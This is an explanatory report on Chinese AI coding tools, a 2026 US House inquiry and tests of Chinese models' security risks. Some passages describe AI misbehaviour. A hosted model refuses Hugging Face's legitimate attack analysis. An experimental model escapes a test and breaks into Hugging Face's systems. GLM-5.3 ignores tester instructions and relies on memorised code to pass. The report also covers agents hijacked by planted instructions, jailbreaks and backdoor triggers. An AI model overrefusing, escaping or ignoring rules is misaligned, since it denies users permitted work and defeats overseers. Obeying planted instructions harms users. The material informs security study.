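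Zhipu's revenue is better evidence because the company has reported it for dates before and after the warning. Its model platform, which sells API access, had annualized revenue (a month's sales multiplied by twelve) of $250 million at the end of March, according to 市值榜's *智谱的增长，下一步看什么？* (2026), and $1 billion in early July. The August figure was $1.6 billion, or $2 billion if calculated from the last week's sales alone.

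Sales had therefore doubled about every seven weeks before the warning. Even on the more generous August figure, they took about eight weeks to double again, so growth was still very fast but did not accelerate after July 8. Annualized revenue also does not reliably predict future sales, because most of Zhipu's customers pay for what they use and can stop at any time.

ZCode had passed a million users by August 11, according to 证券时报's *智谱ZCode用户突破100万 推动复杂任务自主交付*. Zhipu did not say how many paid or used the tool regularly. A new product with a free trial would have gained users in its first weeks even without Beijing's warning. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI launches ZCode to challenge Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2026) reports that new customers got five days free, with up to 5 million tokens a day, and that subscribers got extra usage through July.

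Much larger user counts have been reported for AI office tools, which are a different kind of product. The research firm QuestMobile counted 193 million monthly users of Chinese AI office tools in October, 84 percent more than in July, according to 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). Tencent's WorkBuddy had 36.7 million of them. WorkBuddy can write code, but it also drafts documents and handles data and meetings, so most of its users may never have considered Claude Code.

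水浑报告番国志's *2026年AI平台发展研究报告* (2026) gives WorkBuddy 6.6 million monthly users for July. That number covers only the desktop program, while QuestMobile's covers every device, so comparing the two would not show how much WorkBuddy has grown.

Reorganizations have also made the coding tools harder to track. Alibaba merged QoderWork, the office version of Qoder, into a new product that it began testing on July 27. In October, ByteDance combined its coding tool and its office agent under the name Trae, as TechNode's *ByteDance merges TraeWork and TraeCode into unified TRAE platform* (2026) reported. Later user counts for Trae will therefore include people who never write code.

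It would be most useful to know how many people in China used Claude Code before and after July 8, but Anthropic has no official customers there, and developers who connect through VPNs and relays are hard to count. DoNews' *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that Claude Code was still the most used AI coding tool worldwide, at 39 percent, in a survey of 28,945 developers by the software company JetBrains. The summary gives no separate result for China.

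### What could have moved users

The warning was the last of several events that gave Chinese developers a reason to switch. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, Anthropic closed many Chinese accounts at the end of the month, and news of Alibaba's ban came out on July 3. ZCode was available by July 6.

The account closures put the most direct pressure on individuals. The NVDB's notice let users continue after an upgrade, but a programmer who lost access to Claude in the middle of a project had to find an alternative at once. Some of these programmers probably bought new access from a reseller instead of switching to a Chinese tool, so the number of closed accounts, even if Anthropic published it, would overstate how many users its competitors gained.

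Alibaba's ban caused the most certain shift. According to 虎嗅网, tens of thousands of developers had to move to Qoder by July 10. The ban came five days before the warning, so it could not have been a response to it, but the warning may have made it easier for other employers to follow. Ant Group sent its staff a similar notice soon after Alibaba's, according to 钛媒体. Neither ban brings in much revenue, since Alibaba's own programmers are not paying customers. 虎嗅网 described this kind of migration as a product test that might later persuade outside companies to buy.

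The warning probably had most of its effect through such employers. Chang reported that Cai Peng, the lawyer who expected more companies to follow Alibaba, cited China's drive for technological self-reliance as well as security. A company already moving to Chinese suppliers for self-reliance could use the warning to justify the switch.

Better models explain more of Zhipu's revenue than any of these events. *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%* (李, 2026) reports that customers' token use had risen more than 40-fold since January, while the average API price had doubled. Zhipu also said that GLM-5.3, which followed GLM-5.2 during the summer, completed over 50 percent more coding tasks from start to finish.

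Large buyers drove much of the growth. The ten biggest customers were making 98 times as many calls a day as in January, an increase that doesn't seem to come from individual programmers who had lost their Claude accounts. Some customers may also be outside China, where the NVDB's advice had little influence. TechCentral.ie saw the launch of ZCode as a sign of Chinese developers' international ambitions.

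Zhipu could not have accepted everyone who wanted to switch in July. It had limited new subscriptions to its GLM Coding Plan, the paid service behind ZCode, because demand exceeded its computing capacity, and it lifted the limit only on July 31 (吕, 2026, *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅*). By early September, the plan's middle tier cost 538 yuan a month, up from 149 (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*). The new version included a better model and counted usage differently, so the two prices are not quite comparable. Still, at about $79 a month, the plan was no longer clearly cheap for a developer who had paid for Claude.

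A subscriber to the GLM plan may still be using Claude Code. The plan works with more than 20 coding tools, including Claude Code, and a developer who changes the base URL to Zhipu's server can keep using Anthropic's program with Zhipu's model. This requires no Claude account, so the closures posed no risk to such a developer. Qoder users, meanwhile, can connect Claude with their own key. We therefore can't infer from Zhipu's revenue how many people stopped using Claude Code, or from Qoder's user numbers how many stopped using Claude.

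### Comparisons with Claude Code

In July, 虎嗅网 compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real problems from open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6 percent in April 2026, and Tencent's Hy3 scored 74.4 percent the same month. Trae reached 70.6 percent with a combination of models in 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder reached 69.6 percent. 虎嗅网 concluded that the gap was narrowing, but the 13-point difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Hy3 is large for someone who uses the tool all day.

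These results are out of date because Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and ZCode has switched to GLM-5.4. The scores for Hy3 and Qwen3-Coder also measure only the models, but a coding agent's performance depends partly on the program around the model, which controls what the model can read and which commands it can run.

Zhipu tested that second part on its own benchmark, where GLM-5.2 passed 2.39 percent more tasks in ZCode than in Claude Code. This is a small advantage for a program Zhipu designed around its own model. The test included no Claude model, so it can't show whether ZCode is as good as Claude Code with Claude. A fair comparison would give all five tools the same tasks, each with its best current model.

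Use in public projects is a rough measure of ZCode's popularity. *ZCode*, a page in an online index of coding agents, listed 2,119 public contributions made with the tool on the code-sharing site GitHub as of November 22, which put it tenth among all agents. That is a modest number next to a million users, but companies keep most of their code private, and many people who try a free tool never publish anything made with it.

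The makers report gains among their own programmers but don't compare their tools with Claude Code. Tencent said CodeBuddy had cut coding time by 40 percent. ByteDance was more candid about the limits. According to 数码前沿阁's *字节跳动AI编程工具Trae打破模型开发局限？* (2026), AI writes over 90 percent of an internal team's code, at least ten times as fast as people could, but each person's output of finished work rose only 1.6-fold. Getting the code ready for release had become the slow part.

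虎嗅网 suggested two better measures: the share of AI-written code that developers keep and the share of users who stay after switching. It estimated that companies would find switching worthwhile once developers kept around 85 to 90 percent as much code from a Chinese tool as from Claude Code. If companies switched earlier to satisfy a security rule, their programmers might hardly use the replacement.

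### Data collection by Chinese tools

Developers who switch to a Chinese tool have to trust another company with the same source code, but those who had used a relay no longer have to trust the reseller as well.

The worst documented case of data collection involves two extensions for Microsoft's code editor, which are separate from the four tools. CyberMaterial reports that the extensions, with more than 1.5 million installs between them, worked as AI coding assistants while secretly copying developers' files to servers in China. They captured every edit, which is far more than the marker in Claude Code sent.

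According to Techzine, ZCode lets a developer control a running agent from a phone through WeChat, Feishu or Telegram. Security staff may want to examine this feature because the instructions pass through a messaging company as well as Zhipu, and anyone who takes over the developer's messaging account might be able to direct an agent with access to the source code.

Trae has faced a complaint closer to the one against Anthropic. In July 2025, a year before the NVDB's warning, users accused it of uploading their data, according to DoNews' *Trae*. The Trae team replied that it did not collect private information and promised to improve its telemetry. It also had to explain why its user community had blocked people. The DoNews item does not list the data that Trae uploaded, so readers can't use it to check the team's description.

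## The House inquiry in July 2026: CNBC's report and the DoorDash letter

On July 8, the day of Beijing's warning, CNBC reported that people in Washington were discussing how to keep American companies from relying on Chinese models. Chinese employers were moving their programmers off Claude Code at the time.

### What CNBC reported

The two House committees had announced no new letters since April, but their inquiry had widened. Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*, which reproduces much of CNBC's story, quotes a committee aide as saying investigators were also examining whether the United States had a "sufficient open-weight AI strategy". The aide was concerned that American companies and security teams had to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

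In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked a restricted, hosted American model to help analyze the attack, but the model refused because the request looked like hacking. The company then used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own servers for the analysis, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

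Cursor declined to comment to CNBC. Airbnb said its AI ran overwhelmingly on American models and that it used a limited number of Chinese ones through approved providers in the United States, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Nine months earlier, Airbnb's chief executive had said the company relied heavily on Qwen. Airbnb may have changed its mix of models since then, or only how it described the mix.

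CNBC's story and Beijing's warning appeared on the same day but seem otherwise unrelated. Outlook India connects the inquiry with a different Chinese measure, Beijing's possible limits on foreign access to China's best models. The chairmen mentioned neither Claude Code nor the NVDB in the letter and announcements they published on July 31. CNBC also had little time to react to the warning. Chinese sites had the NVDB's notice by early afternoon in Beijing, the middle of the night in Washington, and the technology site Engadget was summarizing CNBC's story by that evening, Beijing time (Cooper, 2026). CNBC could hardly have gathered comments from two governments, two think tanks and two companies in those few hours.

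The committees had proposed no restrictions, although Engadget's headline said that the US "wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI". The options in CNBC's story came from two Washington think tank analysts, Kyle Chan of Brookings and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security.

### A general ban

Chan told CNBC that "it's ultimately impossible to ban China's open-source AI models" because anyone can download the weights. Congress could make Hugging Face remove Kimi and Qwen, but people could still get the files from a site abroad or from someone who already had them. A company could also run a model on its own servers without sending out anything that would reveal which model it is.

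A ban would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. In an article for the Atlantic Council, JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, asked how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Cursor's Composer 2 would be hard to classify, since Cursor says it did most of the training itself.

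A ban on Chinese models could sharply cut business use even if hobbyists ignored it. Airbnb and DoorDash have shareholders, auditors and a lot to lose, so they would be unlikely to run a banned model in secret. Hosting companies such as Fireworks AI sell access openly and would have to stop.

Chan also objected that a ban could raise First Amendment questions. American courts have held that the constitutional right to free speech can protect source code, and some lawyers argue that it should protect model weights as well. One Lawfare article argues that laws aimed at language models regulate "pure speech" and will probably face strict scrutiny. Under that test, the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Another Lawfare article disagrees, arguing that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights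 "function solely as machine-readable instructions".

The fact that nobody can read a model's weights supports the second view. But a court might care more about the government's reason for the ban. The State Department told CNBC that Chinese models "advance Beijing's narratives". A ban on that ground would target the ideas in a model's answers, and courts are most skeptical of that kind of restriction. A ban based on proven security flaws would be easier to defend. So would a rule about how companies use a model, because using one to review a delivery company's code is very different from publishing.

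Congress may prefer to avoid the question. A bill from Senator Tim Scott would restrict technology deals with countries of concern, but its exemption for speech covers "open-source software meant for public use", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *The ICTS Supply Chain Security Act* (2026). If open weights count as such software, the bill would not stop an American company from downloading Kimi.

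### Limits on contractors and published findings

Chan suggested federal purchasing rules instead, which could stop agencies and government contractors from using Chinese models. The legal risk is lower because, as the Atlantic Council article points out, the government can decline to buy a product without barring anyone else from running it. Some departments had already banned DeepSeek. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would extend such bans to all executive agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *The US Must Win the AI Race*.

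A rule for contractors would affect far more of the private sector. SpaceX, a large federal contractor, was set to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and many other large companies used Cursor's tool. If contractors could not use Chinese models, Cursor would have to replace Kimi or lose many of its customers. The effect would depend largely on whether the rule covered a contractor's whole business or only its government work. If it covered the whole business, it could affect companies that don't know which model is in the software they buy.

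Both analysts also suggested that the government publish what it learns about the risks of Chinese models. Publishing requires no new law and leaves the decision to each company, but it depends on continued testing. On August 13, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, complained that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026)). CAISI was still publishing on other risks. Three weeks earlier, it and its British counterpart had released a joint evaluation of a Chinese model's hacking ability.

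Remler thought the administration might hesitate to act against Chinese models because startups depend on them. Whatever it decided, he expected both Congress and the executive branch to "communicate their interest not to see U.S. companies adopting these models", as the chairmen's letters already did. Just Security lists appearances before "hostile congressional committees" among the forms of pressure officials were considering. A company that receives such a letter has to pay lawyers and collect documents even if it has done nothing wrong, and other companies may avoid Chinese models to escape the same trouble.

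### The July 22 allegation against Moonshot

The dispute intensified after July 16, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

On July 22, Michael Kratsios of the White House science office wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot tapped Anthropic’s Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). He said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, and that the platform could switch quickly between access methods to avoid detection. He also accused the company of training on Nvidia's GB300 systems, including through Thailand. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling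 Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew about the distillation. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

Moonshot denied the charge and attributed K3's abilities to its own innovations. Moonshot employee Randy Xian argued that K3 came out only about two weeks after Fable 5 became available, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* (2026). Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, also concluded from the timeline that "Fable 5 likely had no impact as a distillation teacher".

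Because of the export controls, customers could use Fable 5 only for a few days in June and again from July 1. Fable cannot have shaped most of K3's training, since a model of that size takes far longer than two weeks to train. Moonshot could still have added a late round of training on Fable's answers. The timeline doesn't affect Kratsios's broader claim that Moonshot was distilling American models. Anthropic said that distillation by Chinese labs was real but did not tie its findings to K3.

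Kratsios also defended "legitimate" distillation and open-weight models in the same post. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more threatening and wrote that sanctions and designations on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist, "will be on the table". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that listing a Chinese lab would effectively cut off American access to its models without a license. That is open to doubt, because the list restricts what Americans may supply to a company, and Just Security found it "puzzling" to use export controls against imports. An American business that already had Kimi's weights would not obviously be exporting anything by running them.

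American companies objected at once. In a July 22 letter, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies warned that losing Chinese models would raise their costs while foreign competitors kept access. They cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, where nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others defended open weights in a second letter two days later. Anthropic, which did not sign the industry's appeal, opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models but wanted measures to stop Chinese companies from distilling American ones.

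### The letter to DoorDash

On July 31, the chairmen announced a letter to DoorDash, the food delivery company. Its co-founder Andy Fang had written on X on July 6 that DoorDash's AI code reviewer sent simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder tasks to Claude Fable 5. DoorDash's research group added that the pair cost less than its existing setup of two older Claude models and beat it on DashBench, an internal test.

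DoorDash tested Kimi and Fable as a pair, and Fable, then Anthropic's most powerful widely available model, handled the difficult part. Quartz (2026) reported that both had beaten the older models, which makes Kimi sound stronger than the test showed.

The letter, from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), cites the allegation against Moonshot as a reason for concern. But Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using Fable for K3, while DoorDash was using K2.6. K3 came out ten days after Fang's post. The chairmen also referred to "reported findings", although Kratsios had published only an assertion.

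The chairmen's tone was still much milder than in April, when the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China wrote to Anysphere about "large-scale theft" and "stolen capabilities". In July, they told DoorDash that evidence of unauthorized distillation would not on its own prove that a model contained malicious code or any other defect, but they treated it as information about the supplier that a customer should weigh. The Department of War had listed Alibaba, an investor in Moonshot, as a Chinese military company on June 8. The chairmen also wrote that this listing did not show that Moonshot's models were compromised and did not forbid private companies to use them.

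The chairmen also accepted that companies had practical reasons to choose Chinese models, and that running a model in-house could reduce some of the risk to data. They wanted the government to strengthen American open-weight alternatives, and their November report listed this as its first recommendation. The industry's protests probably had some influence, since the chairmen's footnotes cite news reports about the protests. But the committee aide had already raised the lack of alternatives with CNBC two weeks before the first protest letter.

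The chairmen gave DoorDash until August 14 to list every Chinese model it had tested or used since January 2025 and to hand over its security tests, risk assessments and monthly costs. They also asked when it had first heard of the allegations against Moonshot, what it had changed as a result, and whether it had a plan for replacing Kimi. They requested a briefing by August 21 from staff including those responsible for security, purchasing and legal or compliance review, whereas in April they had asked only for "appropriate personnel".

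The letter was a request, not a subpoena. DoorDash said it looked forward to discussing how it used AI safely, "including American-developed frontier models and open-weight models". ComplexDiscovery reported that by August 17, neither DoorDash nor the committees had said publicly whether the company had handed over any documents.

### "Reduce" or "scrutinize"

The two committees quoted a key sentence of the letter differently. According to the House Select Committee on China, the chairmen wrote that federal policy should "reduce" American companies' reliance on Chinese models "by strengthening" American alternatives. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) uses "scrutinize" instead of "reduce" and lists strengthening American alternatives as a separate aim.

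A copy of the letter on a mailing-service site also uses "scrutinize", so the Homeland Security Committee's version is probably right. The Select Committee may have quoted an earlier draft. The difference matters because "reduce" sets a goal before the inquiry has finished, while "scrutinize" allows that some uses may be acceptable. "Scrutinize" also fits better with the chairmen's statement, in the next sentence, that they were still establishing the facts.

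### The Chinese response

China's commerce ministry answered the July 22 allegation before the DoorDash letter came out. In the July 27 statement that CSET translated, it called the American threats "hegemonic behavior" and promised to take all necessary measures if they caused China substantial harm. It also cited the protest from American startups.

At least one example supports the ministry's claim that American companies distill Chinese models. Fortune reported that Thinking Machines, an American lab, had used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a model it released on July 15.

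On August 2, the state-run Global Times published *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), which quoted Chinese industry experts who called the letter politically driven. One, Xiang Ligang, described it as "brazen interference" in normal commercial decisions and said it might raise costs for American companies and consumers. Another, Li Yong, said American politicians were using national security as a pretext, partly to protect the leading American AI firms.

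Xiang's point about costs is reasonable if companies do give up cheaper Chinese models, though the chairmen had not told DoorDash to stop using Kimi. Li's charge of protectionism is less convincing because the chairmen called in their letter for more American open-weight models, which would compete with Anthropic and OpenAI as well as with Moonshot.

Global Times did not report the chairmen's concession that Chinese models could be competitive and cheaper. It also garbled their next sentence, which said that the commercial benefits did not diminish the national security concerns. Global Times wrote that the letter stressed the need for "diminishing the national security concerns".

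## What tests show about the risks of Chinese models

The chairmen asked DoorDash for its own security tests of Chinese models. Several public tests already existed, and more followed in the autumn. These tests measure different risks, only some of which a company avoids by running a model on its own servers.

| Risk | Does it remain when an American company runs the model itself? |
|---|---|
| User data reaches China | Largely not, unless the company's own software sends the data there |
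| The model has hidden or politically biased behavior | Yes, unless the company finds the behavior and trains it away |
| The model writes insecure code | Yes, though the company can check the code before using it |
| Criminals or spies misuse the model | Yes, whatever the company does, because anyone can download the weights |

### User data and hijacked agents

Testing a model can't show whether its developer passes user data to Beijing, because that depends on who runs the server. CAISI, the US government's testing center, downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), and ran them on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It completed the assessment on July 8, the day of Beijing's warning. A cautious American company would also run the model on servers it controls, so the results apply better to self-hosting than to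 Zhipu's own service.

A self-hosted agent can still leak data if an attacker hijacks it. The attacker plants instructions in a text that the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. The data then goes to the attacker, who could be anywhere.

The best-known number in the American debate concerns this weakness. In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security wrote in *Red Lines* that agents based on DeepSeek were "12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions" than American ones. A footnote credits a CAISI evaluation from September 30, 2025, which compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones, including GPT-5, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The ratio applies only to R1-0528, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models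 Lagging, Risky*. In CAISI's simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data.

CNAS reported the finding in the present tense, but by then R1-0528 was more than a year old and DeepSeek had since released V4. A ratio also doesn't show how often either group of models failed. The result is a good reason not to build an agent on R1-0528, but it is weak evidence about DeepSeek's current models and no evidence about Kimi or Qwen.

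CAISI's newer test shows how much Chinese models can differ. It placed each model in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and gave the attacker four possible goals. For each model and situation, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of the attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This part of the test was small, with one attack goal, one entry point and five runs. CAISI's security tests included Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that DoorDash used to review code. A model that reviews code constantly reads text written by other people, so resistance to hijacking matters more for DoorDash than for a company that uses a model to edit its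 own press releases.

### Censorship and hidden behavior

The 2025 evaluation also measured political bias. BABL AI reports that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives at four times the rate of American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* listed censorship among the possible risks to developers, consumers and national security. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 has no section on censorship, and Ro Khanna complained in August that the center had stopped publishing such findings. CAISI's public figures on bias therefore describe DeepSeek models from 2025.

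Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works for the US military and sells AI testing, published more recent results in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). The firm tested four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. It asked them to write or check software for imaginary US government projects that Beijing would dislike, such as a tool to detect Chinese state hackers. The Chinese models' refusal rates ranged from 8 to 80 percent, while Claude refused 2 percent of the tasks.

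Some of the answers strongly suggest that the refusals stem from the Chinese government's positions. When Booz Allen asked Qwen in Mandarin to build an FBI tip line for Chinese whistleblowers, the model repeated the government's condemnation of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. DeepSeek declined in one run to build a website for a Falun Gong organization, and its visible reasoning included the ban.

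Booz Allen wrote matching tasks about Russia to test whether the models refused China-related work in particular or American government work in general. In the technical appendix to *What's in America's Code?*, it states that every Chinese model accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases". That can't be right if one of those models refused only 8 percent of the China-related tasks. The published list also contains 11 tasks about China but only nine about Russia. The two without a Russian version, the whistleblower tip line and a messaging app for Uyghurs abroad, are among the most likely to trigger censorship. Booz Allen gives no separate refusal rates for the Russian tasks, so readers can't tell how large the difference was.

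Not every refusal was about China. In one case, MiniMax's visible reasoning included a general rule against helping with military systems. The same rule could explain why the model refused to check an American weapon's code for security flaws.

The evidence for censorship is still convincing overall, because two testers found it in several companies' models. Running the weights in the United States doesn't remove the censorship. But behavior that a company couldn't see would be a greater risk to it than refusals, because a programmer who gets a refusal can see it and switch to another model.

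Neither Booz Allen nor CAISI reported a backdoor that a developer had deliberately trained into a Chinese model, which would be the most serious form of hidden behavior. Booz Allen saw no model insert a backdoor into its code and wrote that it had no proof that any model's flaws were intentional. CAISI reported no backdoor in GLM-5.2 or in Kimi K3, which it tested later in July, but those evaluations did not include a search for secret triggers.

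The tests also can't rule out a backdoor. Booz Allen came closest to searching for one when it added 27 phrases to its prompts and looked for changes in the code. But a developer could choose any phrase as a hidden trigger, and the Anthropic experiment with the years 2023 and 2024 showed that such a trigger can survive later safety training. A suspected backdoor is therefore hard to confirm and almost impossible to disprove, in American models as well as Chinese ones.

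### Insecure code

The same Booz Allen study tested the security of code written by the models. The testers asked each model to build ordinary business software, such as a login system or an administrator's console, then repeated the request with a phrase saying that the code was for a US federal agency. They compared the results using a score that combined the number and severity of security flaws.

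With that phrase, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent. DeepSeek's and MiniMax's scores also rose, one by 20 percent and the other by 5 percent. Kimi's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 percent. According to Booz Allen, the flaws often got past standard security scanners and code review.

The basic design is sound because only the added phrase differed between the two requests. The firm also repeated key tests up to 15 times, which matters because a model can write safe code on one attempt and flawed code on the next. The security company CrowdStrike had reported a similar pattern in late 2025. According to Booz Allen, that research found that certain trigger words lowered the average quality of a model's code but did not make every answer worse.

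Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests, which produced about 460,000 lines of code, but it scored only 1,016 of the tests for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly, that would be about 200 per model, or seven or eight per model for each of the 27 phrases. The firm does not say how many runs the 130 percent figure is based on. It attributes the missing scores to refusals, which is puzzling because 70 percent of all runs went unscored, while only one of the five models refused more than 54 percent of even the politically sensitive tasks.

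The test included only one American model, so the results also can't show that a model's nationality caused the difference. That model, Claude Opus 4.6, was one of the strongest coding models available in early 2026, and a weaker American model might also have written worse code for a federal agency. The phrase had no effect on Kimi, which was made by a Chinese lab, and this counts against a simple national explanation. Testing several American open-weight models would help separate the effect of nationality from that of coding ability.

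For the companies in the House inquiry, these findings are less alarming than the headline number. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which did best of the four models, although Cursor's retraining may have changed how it responds. Airbnb uses Qwen, but for customer service. DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 to find problems in code. Booz Allen tested a similar task by having the models look for ten flaws it had planted in a program of about 700 lines, but it did not publish how many each model found.

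Insecure code is also the risk that companies can do the most about, because they can review and test what the model writes before using it, as they should with code from any model. Booz Allen went further and recommended banning Chinese models from US government systems and critical infrastructure. A precautionary ban for military software is defensible on this evidence, but the study doesn't justify treating all Chinese models alike.

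### Misuse of capable models

The three risks above affect the company that uses a model. A capable model with weak safeguards can also help someone attack the computers of people who have never used it. Criminals could still download Kimi even if DoorDash stopped using it.

Safeguards have improved in at least one Chinese lab's models. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests after a jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models, according to BABL AI. In 2026, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests CAISI gave it that had a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

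But GLM-5.2 was much more willing to help when nobody mentioned a bad purpose. It never refused in ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct, so the result shows how willing the model was to help but not how dangerous its answers were.

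These refusal rates are the best case for an open-weight model. CAISI noted that anyone who runs the weights can get around the safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks. The model's capabilities therefore matter more than its refusal rates.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and scores how far the model gets toward a working exploit. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) used it for a joint evaluation of Kimi K3. According to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, Zhipu reported its own results for GLM-5.3, along with a score for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

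| Model | How users get it | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hosted | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Hosted | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights | 54.4% | Zhipu |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hosted, selected customers | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Hosted, selected customers | 78.0% | Zhipu |

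The scores are not fully comparable, since the joint evaluation gave GLM-5.2 24 percent, slightly more than CAISI's own report did. CAISI also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from them. But the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in about two months is far too large to come from differences in method.

The British and American testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the full attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off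 alarms, so a real company with a competent security team would be harder to attack.

### GLM-5.3

Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 on August 14. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

CAISI reported on September 17 that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cited that finding alongside their own tests at Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. They wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

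Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had an interest in this result, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 very capable. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tried it on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

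A separate test by Irregular gave a reason to be cautious about such scores. GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had inserted into open-source programs. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model relied on its memory of the original code. A model that remembers the correct version can spot a change without much skill, so it may do worse on private software it has never seen. Irregular had observed the same behavior in closed models.

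GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code after the testers told it not to. This matters to a company that runs the model itself, because an agent that ignores a rule in a test may also ignore one about which files to leave alone. Irregular advised companies to check how well a model obeys restrictions before giving it more access.

Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. The British institute AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. According to AISI, the delay gives defenders who can use the best closed systems a chance to act before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards.

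Open weights help defenders too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge and as Hugging Face found after its own break-in. On October 6, Nathan Lambert, the researcher who had doubted the Fable distillation claim, argued that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights came out (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

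His point counts against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because a month is short and an attacker who uses a private copy leaves no records with Zhipu. Investigators may never learn which model, if any, an attacker used.

### The South Korean breaches

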